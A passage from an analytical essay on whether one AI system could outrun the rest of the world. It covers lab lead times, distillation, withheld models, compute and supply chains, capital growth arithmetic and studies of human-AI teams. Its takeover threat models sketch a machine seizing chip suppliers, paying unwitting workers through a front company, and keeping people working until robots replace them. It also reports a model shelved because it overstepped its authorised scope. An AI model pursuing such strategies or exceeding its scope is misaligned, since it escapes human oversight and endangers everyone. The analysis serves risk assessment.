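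A company can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of those laboratories deny it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026, and that developers now hide their models' reasoning, which is especially useful to copy.

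Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because a model trained on another's answers learns mainly what the other model can do and is allowed to show. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest cyber tasks. This is plausible because American developers restrict answers to those tasks, but a shortage of computing power or good training data could have had the same effect.

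Finally, spies or employees can steal secrets, or the parameters of a finished model. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. Successful thefts rarely become public, so we can learn little from the known cases about how common theft is. A stolen model would close the gap immediately, but the thief would still need enough chips to run many copies and the skill to build the next version.

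These channels differ in speed and in what they require. Distillation requires the leader to offer its model to customers, and publication requires it to be willing to share. A leader that stopped publishing and offering its model to customers would still lose some secrets through theft and employees changing jobs, but it would remove much of what keeps followers close.

### When a short lead becomes a large one

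The main objection to finding short lags reassuring is that the same lead in time means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of roughly four months. Assuming capability doubles as quickly as the time horizon, the table shows how many times as capable as a rival the leader would be at these two rates and at a much faster one.

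| Leader's lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Four months | 2 | 2.6 | 16 |
| Six and a half months | 3.1 | 4.7 | 91 |
| Nine months | 4.8 | 8.4 | 512 |

At today's pace, two rivals that were each four months behind could together match the leader, if their capabilities added up. If capability doubled every month, matching the leader would take sixteen such rivals. Perhaps half a dozen laboratories are within a few months of the leader, so growth that fast could put one machine ahead of all its close competitors combined.

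Doubling the time horizon may not double a system's power, though. A system that can do a two-day task might be far more useful than one that can only do a one-day task if the longer task is designing a new AI model, or only slightly more useful if people can easily split the work in two.

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. A four-month lead now equals about 4.7 points, compared with about 2.5 at the earlier pace. Since September 2024, however, the score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to Anthropic's estimate. The time horizon can therefore keep growing exponentially without its growth rate rising.

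The objection also assumes that followers' lag, measured in months, stays constant as progress speeds up. The evidence for this is mixed. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 but only about four months to produce a serious rival to o1-preview, and their lag on cyber tasks shrank during 2025 and early 2026. But their average lag on Epoch's index rose from three months to four. Followers have kept up with faster growth fairly well so far, though this growth is still much slower than a doubling every month.

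Forethought's essay argued that lags may shrink somewhat because followers will also have AI to help them copy. But some steps won't speed up nearly as much. Building a data centre takes a long time however clever the software is, and an engineer who changes jobs brings knowledge that may be months old by the time she can use it. If the leader went through several doublings before its rivals could train one new model, even their usual lag of months would leave them far behind. Whether growth becomes that fast depends largely on how strong the research loop is.

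### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public comparisons may also miss the leader's best model. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag may be too low, because leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models private for commercial or safety reasons. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* reports that they are seven months behind on a test about assembling furniture.

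In several prominent cases in 2026, developers withheld models from the public. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it described the model as being in the same class as its more restricted Mythos models, but made safe for general use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers couldn't evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Fable 5 was also awkward to test, because it passed about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

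OpenAI restricted some of a model's abilities instead of the whole model. When it began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios reported that it planned to limit the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI treated GPT-6.2 Astra similarly in November. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news article, reports that OpenAI filters some security requests and plans to give more verified specialists access to less restricted tools through a programme called Daybreak. A rival or customer who tests the public version will therefore underestimate what the model can do in cybersecurity. The public and full versions should differ little in most other fields.

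OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders never learned how capable it was, but a model that oversteps its instructions may also be too risky for the company to use in its own research, in which case having it would bring little advantage. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks after that report.

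The most striking case is in mathematics. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors. In September, it had used the same model for a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. So for at least several weeks, OpenAI had a model with unusual mathematical ability that nobody outside the company could test.

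None of this shows that OpenAI was far ahead in general. A model can be outstanding at mathematics and ordinary at running a business, and the number of manuscripts doesn't measure how good or difficult the work was. Other companies may have had something similar. Epoch lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and gives it no overall score.

Withheld models are weak evidence of a hidden lead, because rivals may be withholding models too. Suppose the leader's public models are four months ahead of its rival's. If the leader keeps new models private for three months and the rival for one, the real lead is six months (4 + 3 − 1). If both wait three months, the real lead is still four, however impressive the leader's private model looks. People know about some of the leaders' delays but very little about their rivals'.

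The gap is more worrying when the rival develops open-weight models. Most Chinese companies release their best models, according to 80,000 Hours, so they probably release them soon after developing them. An American company that holds back its own models might then be well over half a year ahead. Withholding a model also slows rivals down by preventing distillation, in which they train their models on its outputs. ChinaTalk suggests that if American laboratories delayed their releases by six months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between released models might look much the same as before, while the gap between the best private models stayed as large or grew.

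Restricted models can still benefit people outside the company. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview publicly, Anthropic let partner organisations use it to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Other models and more determined searching may explain part of the rise, but Mythos Preview evidently benefited people outside Anthropic. Its use also left public evidence, whereas a company that used its best model only to design the next one might leave hardly any.

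## What one machine would still need from others

An AI system far ahead of every rival would still run on other firms' chips and other people's electricity. Hall expected an AI to go on buying such things from specialists, while Kokotajlo thinks a company with the best AI would buy them only until it could replace the sellers. They also disagree about whether depending on others would hold the AI back.

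The machine would stop at once without electricity, but it could carry on for years without new chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that developers were still training frontier models on a typical leading chip almost four years after its release. But the machine's rivals would be buying better chips in the meantime.

### Who owns the computers and who uses them

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, with about a quarter.

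The companies that build the leading models often rent the computers they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose which ads people see. Even if every computer OpenAI used had been running copies of one system with one set of aims, that machine would have had about an eighth of the total.

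A developer that rents its computers also depends on their owner, which may be a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. The owner can cut off a developer whose AI behaves dangerously, but if the AI ran in several companies' data centres, all of them would have to cut it off.

Computing power is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's total. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may explain part of the difference between the two Chinese shares. The American government could therefore seize or switch off far more of the world's AI than any company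 could.

Hundreds of millions of people use the leading language models, far more than own them, and users' payments help to fund the next data centres. A developer that used all its computers for its own machine's projects would lose that income.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computers faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI considers what would happen if the two companies started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it every year, while the world's total tripled. After *t* years their share would be

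20% × (4/3)^*t*

which passes 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they would have almost nobody left to take computers from, so they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling alone would bring spending to $16 trillion in 2031, about a seventh of everything the world now produces. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had dramatically sped up economic growth.

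But that limit might come too late to stop a single machine. A developer that started with 12% of AI computing power and grew at the same pace would have more than everyone else combined after about five years.

### Spending and its limits

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the latest capital spending plans of the four biggest spenders and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The total is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon, the biggest spender, accounts for about 30% of it, so no company is close to outspending the other three together.

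These companies also need other people's money. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling new shares and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors may not keep providing money indefinitely. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting third-quarter results.

Even a company with enough money can't always get the computers it wants. Microsoft cut its plans by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer as saying that demand still exceeded supply.

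### The suppliers behind a data centre

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the leading designs. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Three other companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging.

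| What a data centre needs | Main suppliers | How scarce it is |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | No other supplier |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% of world output | AI used about 12% of output in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | AI used over 90% of supply in 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | AI used over 90% of capacity in 2025 |
| Electricity | Local power companies and grids | New sites often wait for a connection |

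Epoch AI's figures for AI's share cover the four largest designers of AI chips. These figures suggest that AI companies could in principle quickly get about eight times as many processors by outbidding the makers of phones and other devices. But they already take nearly all the memory and packaging, so more of either requires new production lines. TSMC has been adding packaging capacity quickly, and TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a projection that the shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026.

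Manufacturing also takes time. TSMC makes the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and installing the chips can take from a few weeks to three months. If a machine's abilities doubled every month, they would double nearly four times before the chips it ordered shipped.

China's experience gives some idea of how hard it is to manage without these suppliers. American export controls have pushed Huawei into building its AI chips through a separate chain of factories. China has money, engineers and a huge manufacturing industry, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be about 1% if Huawei can't get foreign memory. A machine that people were trying to isolate would face similar restrictions without a country's support. It might be much better than Huawei's engineers at getting around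 the restrictions, but it would still need the equipment.

A machine could also target a sole supplier. If it gained control of TSMC or ASML, it could keep new chips from everyone else, because the rest of the world depends on these companies too. The companies give people power over a machine only as long as people control them.

Electricity is hard to get in bulk, though small amounts are easier to find. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego uses on average. It had overtaken Colossus 2, which had 946 megawatts. All the world's AI data centres together could draw tens of gigawatts by late 2025, so even New Carlisle has only a few per cent of the total.

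Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects companies to build half of the data centres they have proposed above 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned power. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how soon a site can get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks, because projects get stuck waiting for permits and grid connections. A machine might quickly write an application with no errors, but a planning committee would still take months to consider it.

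### Skills that nobody wrote down

A machine that owned a chip factory would also need to know how to run it, so Vinding's point about unwritten practical knowledge applies. Sotala replied in 2017 that such knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, at which AI was quickly improving. Programs of that time needed around ten million labelled examples to match people at a task, but he expected companies to collect the data. He pointed out that software already directed Amazon's warehouse workers, Foxconn was automating its factories, and Uber was trying to replace its drivers.

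These examples have had mixed results. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, but Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Nobody can write down everything a good driver knows, so Waymo's success supports Sotala's argument. That success took a long time, since the project that became Waymo started at Google in 2009. Amazon put its millionth robot to work in 2025 and still employed about one and a half million people. Foxconn still employs hundreds of thousands.

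In laboratories too, machines can do routine work more easily than they can interpret the results. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, spent 17 days mixing and heating powders with very little human help. Its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials, but other chemists argued that its software had misidentified many of them.

Chipmaking is probably the best example for Vinding's argument. TSMC had every document about its own methods when it built its first factory in Arizona, but in 2023 it delayed the opening by a year because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. The factory eventually started making advanced chips, so the knowledge could be transferred, but this required experienced people as well as documents.

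The ten-million rule no longer holds for written tasks, because language models have changed since 2017. They learn from ordinary text and can often pick up a new task from a few examples. But people have never recorded how their hands move in the way they have recorded their words. Robotics companies now collect data on hand movements by filming people at work or having them steer robots remotely, which is the sort of investment Sotala predicted.

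Sotala's reply also assumed that human-level AI would arrive only after several more decades of automation, by which time machines would have absorbed most of the unwritten knowledge. If such AI arrives within a few years, much of that knowledge will still be in people's heads, and Vinding's objection will be stronger.

A machine could get around the problem for a while by hiring people. It could watch a technician through a camera, advise her through an earpiece, and learn from what she did. It would still need human workers, but they wouldn't necessarily have any power over it. They might not even know they were working for an AI if it paid them through an ordinary company.

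### How fast robots and factories could multiply

A simple calculation shows what it would take for physical capital to double once a year, as Forethought expects soon after human-level AI arrives. Let *i* be the share of output that goes into new machines and buildings, *q* the yearly output from each dollar's worth of existing capital, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital then grows at a yearly rate of

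*i* × *q* − *d*

The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital and produces roughly $110 trillion a year, so *q* is about 0.275. The table assumes that 5% of capital wears out each year and that growth compounds continuously.

| Share of output reinvested | Output per dollar of capital | Time for capital to double |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Same as today | 37 years |
| 100% | Same as today | 3.1 years |
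| 100% | 2.7 times today's | 1 year |
| 100% | 30 times today's | 1 month |

Reinvesting everything makes the biggest difference. Human economies can't do it, because people have to consume some of what they produce, but an economy made up entirely of machines might come close. To double every year, it would also need nearly three times as much output from each dollar of capital. This is conceivable, since a factory that runs 40 hours a week could run for 168 if robots did the work, which would multiply its output by about four as long as its suppliers kept up. Chip factories already run day and night, however, so longer hours would help least in the part of the economy that a machine would most need to speed up.

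The calculation is crude because much of the world's capital is housing and roads, which a machine economy could mostly do without, and much of today's output is services that can't be turned into robots. Still, doubling every month looks out of reach for factories like today's, and a machine would have to invent a very different way of making things to grow that fast.

Parts of the AI industry already grow at about the rate Forethought expects. TSMC's packaging capacity rose nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, by the estimates that Epoch AI uses. The AI computing power that chipmakers add each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But these industries were small and could draw workers, steel and electricity from a much larger economy. An industry that makes up 1% of the economy can double about six and a half times before it has absorbed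 the other 99%. A machine that cut itself off from that economy would have to make all its own inputs, and would probably grow more slowly.

Factories around the world installed roughly half a million industrial robots a year from 2021 to 2024. The number installed each year hardly grew, even though AI improved enormously in that time, which suggests that progress in AI doesn't automatically lead to more robots. Better software might still cause a boom by making robots useful for many more jobs, especially if carmakers converted their factories to build them.

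Suppose a machine did gain control of $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every year. If the rest of the world's capital grew by 3% a year, the machine would match it after about nine years. If other people used their own AI and robots to double their capital every two years, matching it would take about seventeen years. Hall's supporters can fairly say that this gives everyone else a long time to notice and respond. The machine would also be easy to find, since it would own some of the world's largest factories.

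Yudkowsky would answer that a machine could seize factories instead of building them. That would be faster, but people would still have to keep them running. The world has more than three billion workers and only a few million industrial robots, most of them arms fixed to a factory floor. A machine that killed everyone in 2026 would soon lose electricity, because robots could not maintain the power stations and the grid. A machine that planned ahead would therefore keep people alive and working until it had enough robots to replace them, though it could take control of governments and companies well before then.

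## Whether people still add to what machines do

A machine may need people to repair power lines without benefiting from their opinions. The critics claim that a runaway machine would still need workers, and they also expect people who use AI to stay ahead of AI that works alone, so that better machines make everybody else more capable too. This second claim is true only as long as people contribute something the machine lacks, such as information, judgment or a goal worth pursuing.

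Many studies test only whether people do better with AI than without it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI system 90%, and the doctor with the AI's advice 80%. The AI has helped the doctor, but a hospital that cared only about accuracy would let the AI decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call a gain over people alone "augmentation" and a gain over both people alone and AI alone "synergy". The critics' claim that one machine could not overtake humans and machines together depends on synergy.

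### How a weaker partner can help

A partner who is worse at a task can still be useful by making different mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine both estimate some quantity, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The person's typical error is *h*, the machine's is *m*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. The most accurate weighted average of the two estimates gives the person some positive weight only if

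*ρ* < *m* / *h*

If the machine's errors are half as large as the person's, the person helps as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. In the table, the machine's typical error is 1 and the correlation is zero. A correlation of zero favors the person, because an AI system that learned from human writing probably shares many human mistakes.

| Person's typical error | Best weight for the person | Team's error at that weight | Team's error at equal weights |
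|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.98 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.995 | 5.02 |

A person whose errors are five times as large as the machine's can reduce the machine's error by about 2% at best. If the team gives their judgments equal weight, its error is more than twice the machine's. So as machines improve, people have less to add and can do more damage by insisting on their own view.

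### What happened in chess

Chess is the usual example of people and computers beating computers alone. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament let people and programs compete alone or in teams. Two American amateurs won it with several programs on ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than the strength of the player.

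Nobody knows exactly when people stopped improving on the play of chess programs. Mixed teams still did well in freestyle events for some years, but these events became rare, and many strong players now think that overruling the best program usually produces a worse move. The best programs have ratings above 3,500, while no person has ever reached 2,900. With a 600-point gap, the weaker side should score about 3% of the points in a match, though this estimate is rough because programs earn their ratings mainly against one another.

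The evidence that people improved on chess programs was weak even when human-machine teams were winning. There were few tournaments, players chose their own equipment, and a team with several programs had more computing power than one program on one computer. Some of what looked like human skill may have come from the extra machines. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs, provides little evidence either. Nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw, so a small human contribution wouldn't show in the results.

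### Experiments with human-AI teams

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for synergy more systematically by combining 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tests with different scales.

On average, the human-machine teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the machine alone, whichever was better. The result depended heavily on whether the people or the machine did better alone.

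| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People choose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| People create something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone beats people alone | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of these teams, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an earlier experiment that used the same setup for different tasks. When recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

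If the person's and the machine's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would have been right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. The bird team came fairly close to that limit. The review team often had a correct answer available but chose the wrong one.

The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and better ones probably beat people at more of the same tasks. More teams will then belong in the table's last row unless the way people work with AI also improves. There is some room for improvement. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI different parts of the work in advance, and those teams did slightly better than either alone, though this could be chance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and elsewhere, attributes the pessimistic average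 to experiments designed with too little attention to human learning. People may well need practice before they know when to trust an AI system, but decades of practice with computers didn't keep chess players useful.

Later studies in medicine found similar results. In a randomised trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford reported a larger gap after giving medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them.

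Both comparisons favor the machine, because it received a complete written description of the case. In a real clinic, somebody has to notice the rash, ask about the medicine the patient forgot to mention, and decide which tests to order. Bean's volunteers often left out important details, but a model with no patient to talk to would have had no information at all.

Forecasting offers a better case for synergy. In 2025, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater described an AI system that forecast about as well as expert human forecasters on one public test. On harder questions from prediction markets, it did worse than the market price, which reflects the bets of many traders. But an average of the AI's forecast and the market price did better than the market price alone, because the AI's errors differed from the market's. People could improve a stronger AI's forecasts in the same way,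 but their weight in the best average would shrink as the AI improved.

### Research with little human help

People might have more to add to a research project, which is a much larger task than choosing between two diagnoses. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data reaching a model no longer resemble its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

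The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The human authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect the change in the data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

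The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. A second test, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, produced similar failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already sceptical of imminent runaway self-improvement. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the failures suggest that a person might have helped by deciding to drop a bad approach while there was time to try another. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether an hour of human advice on the second day would have been enough.

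Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came closer to testing that. They work at or with Anthropic and also built their agents on Claude Opus 4.8. Each group of five agents tried to train one kind of bad behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users, out of a small language model. The agents proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and repeated this for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour and worked on larger models.

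Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was unfair, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have scored well partly by luck.

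Chen and colleagues also tested more directly whether people add anything. They started 30 new runs with a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. But both sets of agents had read the same human research papers, so the experiment shows only that one more idea from an expert didn't help.

In Chen's experiment, people chose which behaviours to fix and which tests to use, and a computer could score each attempt. The agents in Kirgis's experiment had to decide for themselves what a convincing answer would look like. Current agents seem to need people much less once somebody has defined a way to score solutions to a problem. The laboratories' own measures of automation fit this pattern, since Claude's lead over human researchers was far larger at speeding up code than at deciding what to do next.

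If people's main contribution is to choose the target, they may contribute a great deal with very little work. But a machine whose only goal is to become more capable already has fairly good targets, such as faster code and higher test scores, so it needs human judgment less than a machine that must find out what people want.

### When a whole company uses AI

Software companies were among the first to use AI heavily, so they offer the best evidence on large teams of people and machines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output of code changes within a year and gave them unlimited use of AI tools.

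Over ten months, the average active developer went from 21 changes a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90% of all changes. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI after allowing for trends that affected everyone, though other statistical methods give smaller effects. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept growing for months, which suggests that developers get more from AI with practice. The gain was much smaller in old code than in new, which may help explain why programmers working on mature projects were 19% slower with AI in METR's early-2025 experiment.

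The number of changes at the company roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 changes made before, there were later about 310, and the number without human review rose from 11 to 99, or about ninefold. Automated reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end.

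AI tools have increased changes to code more than releases of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. AI tools raised the number of "commits", or saved sets of changes, by up to 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

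The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't release software. Without those agents, the rise in commits is 140%, still far above 30%. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues found an even weaker link between AI use and output. On their data page (2026), they estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised developers' output of code by 3.6%.

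Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In the simplest version, with both counting equally, the output *Y* of one stage is

*Y* = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of AI-written code that reaches the stage and *H* is the human effort there. Both start at 1. If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. If *A* grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would not raise it noticeably further. If human effort doubles along with *A*, output doubles.

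These software studies measure how much machines help people. Neither He's study nor Demirer's compared people using machines with machines that wrote, reviewed and released software on their own, so we can't tell from the results which would do better.

### A check or a bottleneck

These results may mean that people are a necessary check. AI produces a great deal of code, much of it poor or unwanted, and people select what is worth releasing. On this reading, a machine working alone would release more code and get less of it right. The results could also mean that people are a bottleneck, doing the last steps only because AI hasn't yet taken them over. In that case, a machine that could do those steps would far outperform human teams. The elasticity of 0.25 is consistent with both readings because it describes how output depends on human effort now, not whether a better AI could replace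 that effort.

If people are a necessary check, quality should fall when they check less. Something close to this was tried at He's company, where human review declined. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, and soon after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. This favours the bottleneck reading, but only for mistakes that show up quickly. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may become hard to change.

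Some human checks were also weaker than they looked, and nothing is lost by removing a reviewer who only clicks "approve". Humans approved about half of all the company's changes without a written comment, both before and after AI took over the writing. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Developers with no established role in a project got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

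Research gives more support to the view that people are useful as a check on machines. The experts in Kirgis's study could tell which faults were fatal, whereas the agents gave them about the same weight as minor complaints. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, warns that in research on making AI safe, where many questions have no clear test of success, people and agents may both overlook the same systematic errors and become falsely confident. Such research may need a human check, but the check may not prevent it from going wrong.

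People therefore seem more likely to slow work down when tests can quickly show whether something works, and to be more useful for catching mistakes when success is a matter of judgment. A single machine racing the rest of the world would gain most by dropping people from the first kind of work, which includes much of programming and chip design. Dropping them from open-ended research would be riskier, but only until AI judgment improves, and nothing in these studies suggests that it can't.

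### If people add little

Even if human help becomes worthless, a single machine does not automatically overtake everyone, because the rest of the world has AI of its own. This is the critics' strongest remaining argument. It holds even if people add nothing to what machines do, as long as other people's machines stay good enough and numerous enough.

Suppose a single machine runs on 12% of the world's AI computing power, about the share OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Everyone else has the other 88% but uses AI that is four months behind. The machine gets twice as much out of each chip as everyone else does if AI capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as much if capability doubles every month. The table shows the total capability of the rest of the world's AI, with the machine's set at 1.

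| Effect of people on the rest of the world's AI | Capability doubles every four months | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| They raise its output by 20% | 4.4 | 0.55 |
| They add nothing | 3.7 | 0.46 |
| They halve its output by slowing it down | 1.8 | 0.23 |

In this example, the speed of progress and the others' computing power decide who is ahead, and people's contribution never does. People matter more when the two sides are close. If only half of the others' chips ran comparable AI, the others would be 1.8 times as capable as the machine at the slower pace of progress. Human reviews that halved the others' output would then put them slightly behind the machine.

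A government or company in that position would be tempted to stop reviewing what its AI does. Stopping might keep the rest of the world level with the single machine, but it would also move the world towards the machine economy in which people no longer have a say. The sum also counts every other AI system as on the rest of the world's side, but if nobody checked those systems, that would depend on the systems themselves.

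## Whether many AI systems check one another or act as one

Suppose again that everyone else's AI adds up to about 3.7 times the capability of a single machine. If systems with about 36% of that combined capability joined the single machine, the two sides would be equal. If systems merely stood aside, the sides would be equal once about 73% of the combined capability was withdrawn. Many AI systems therefore restrain a powerful one only if enough of them are independent of it and willing to oppose it.

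Critics of the idea that one machine could overtake everyone else have mostly counted on competitors to oppose such a machine. Hall was less sure, because he feared that an idea could spread through a whole community of AIs in minutes.

### What makes systems independent

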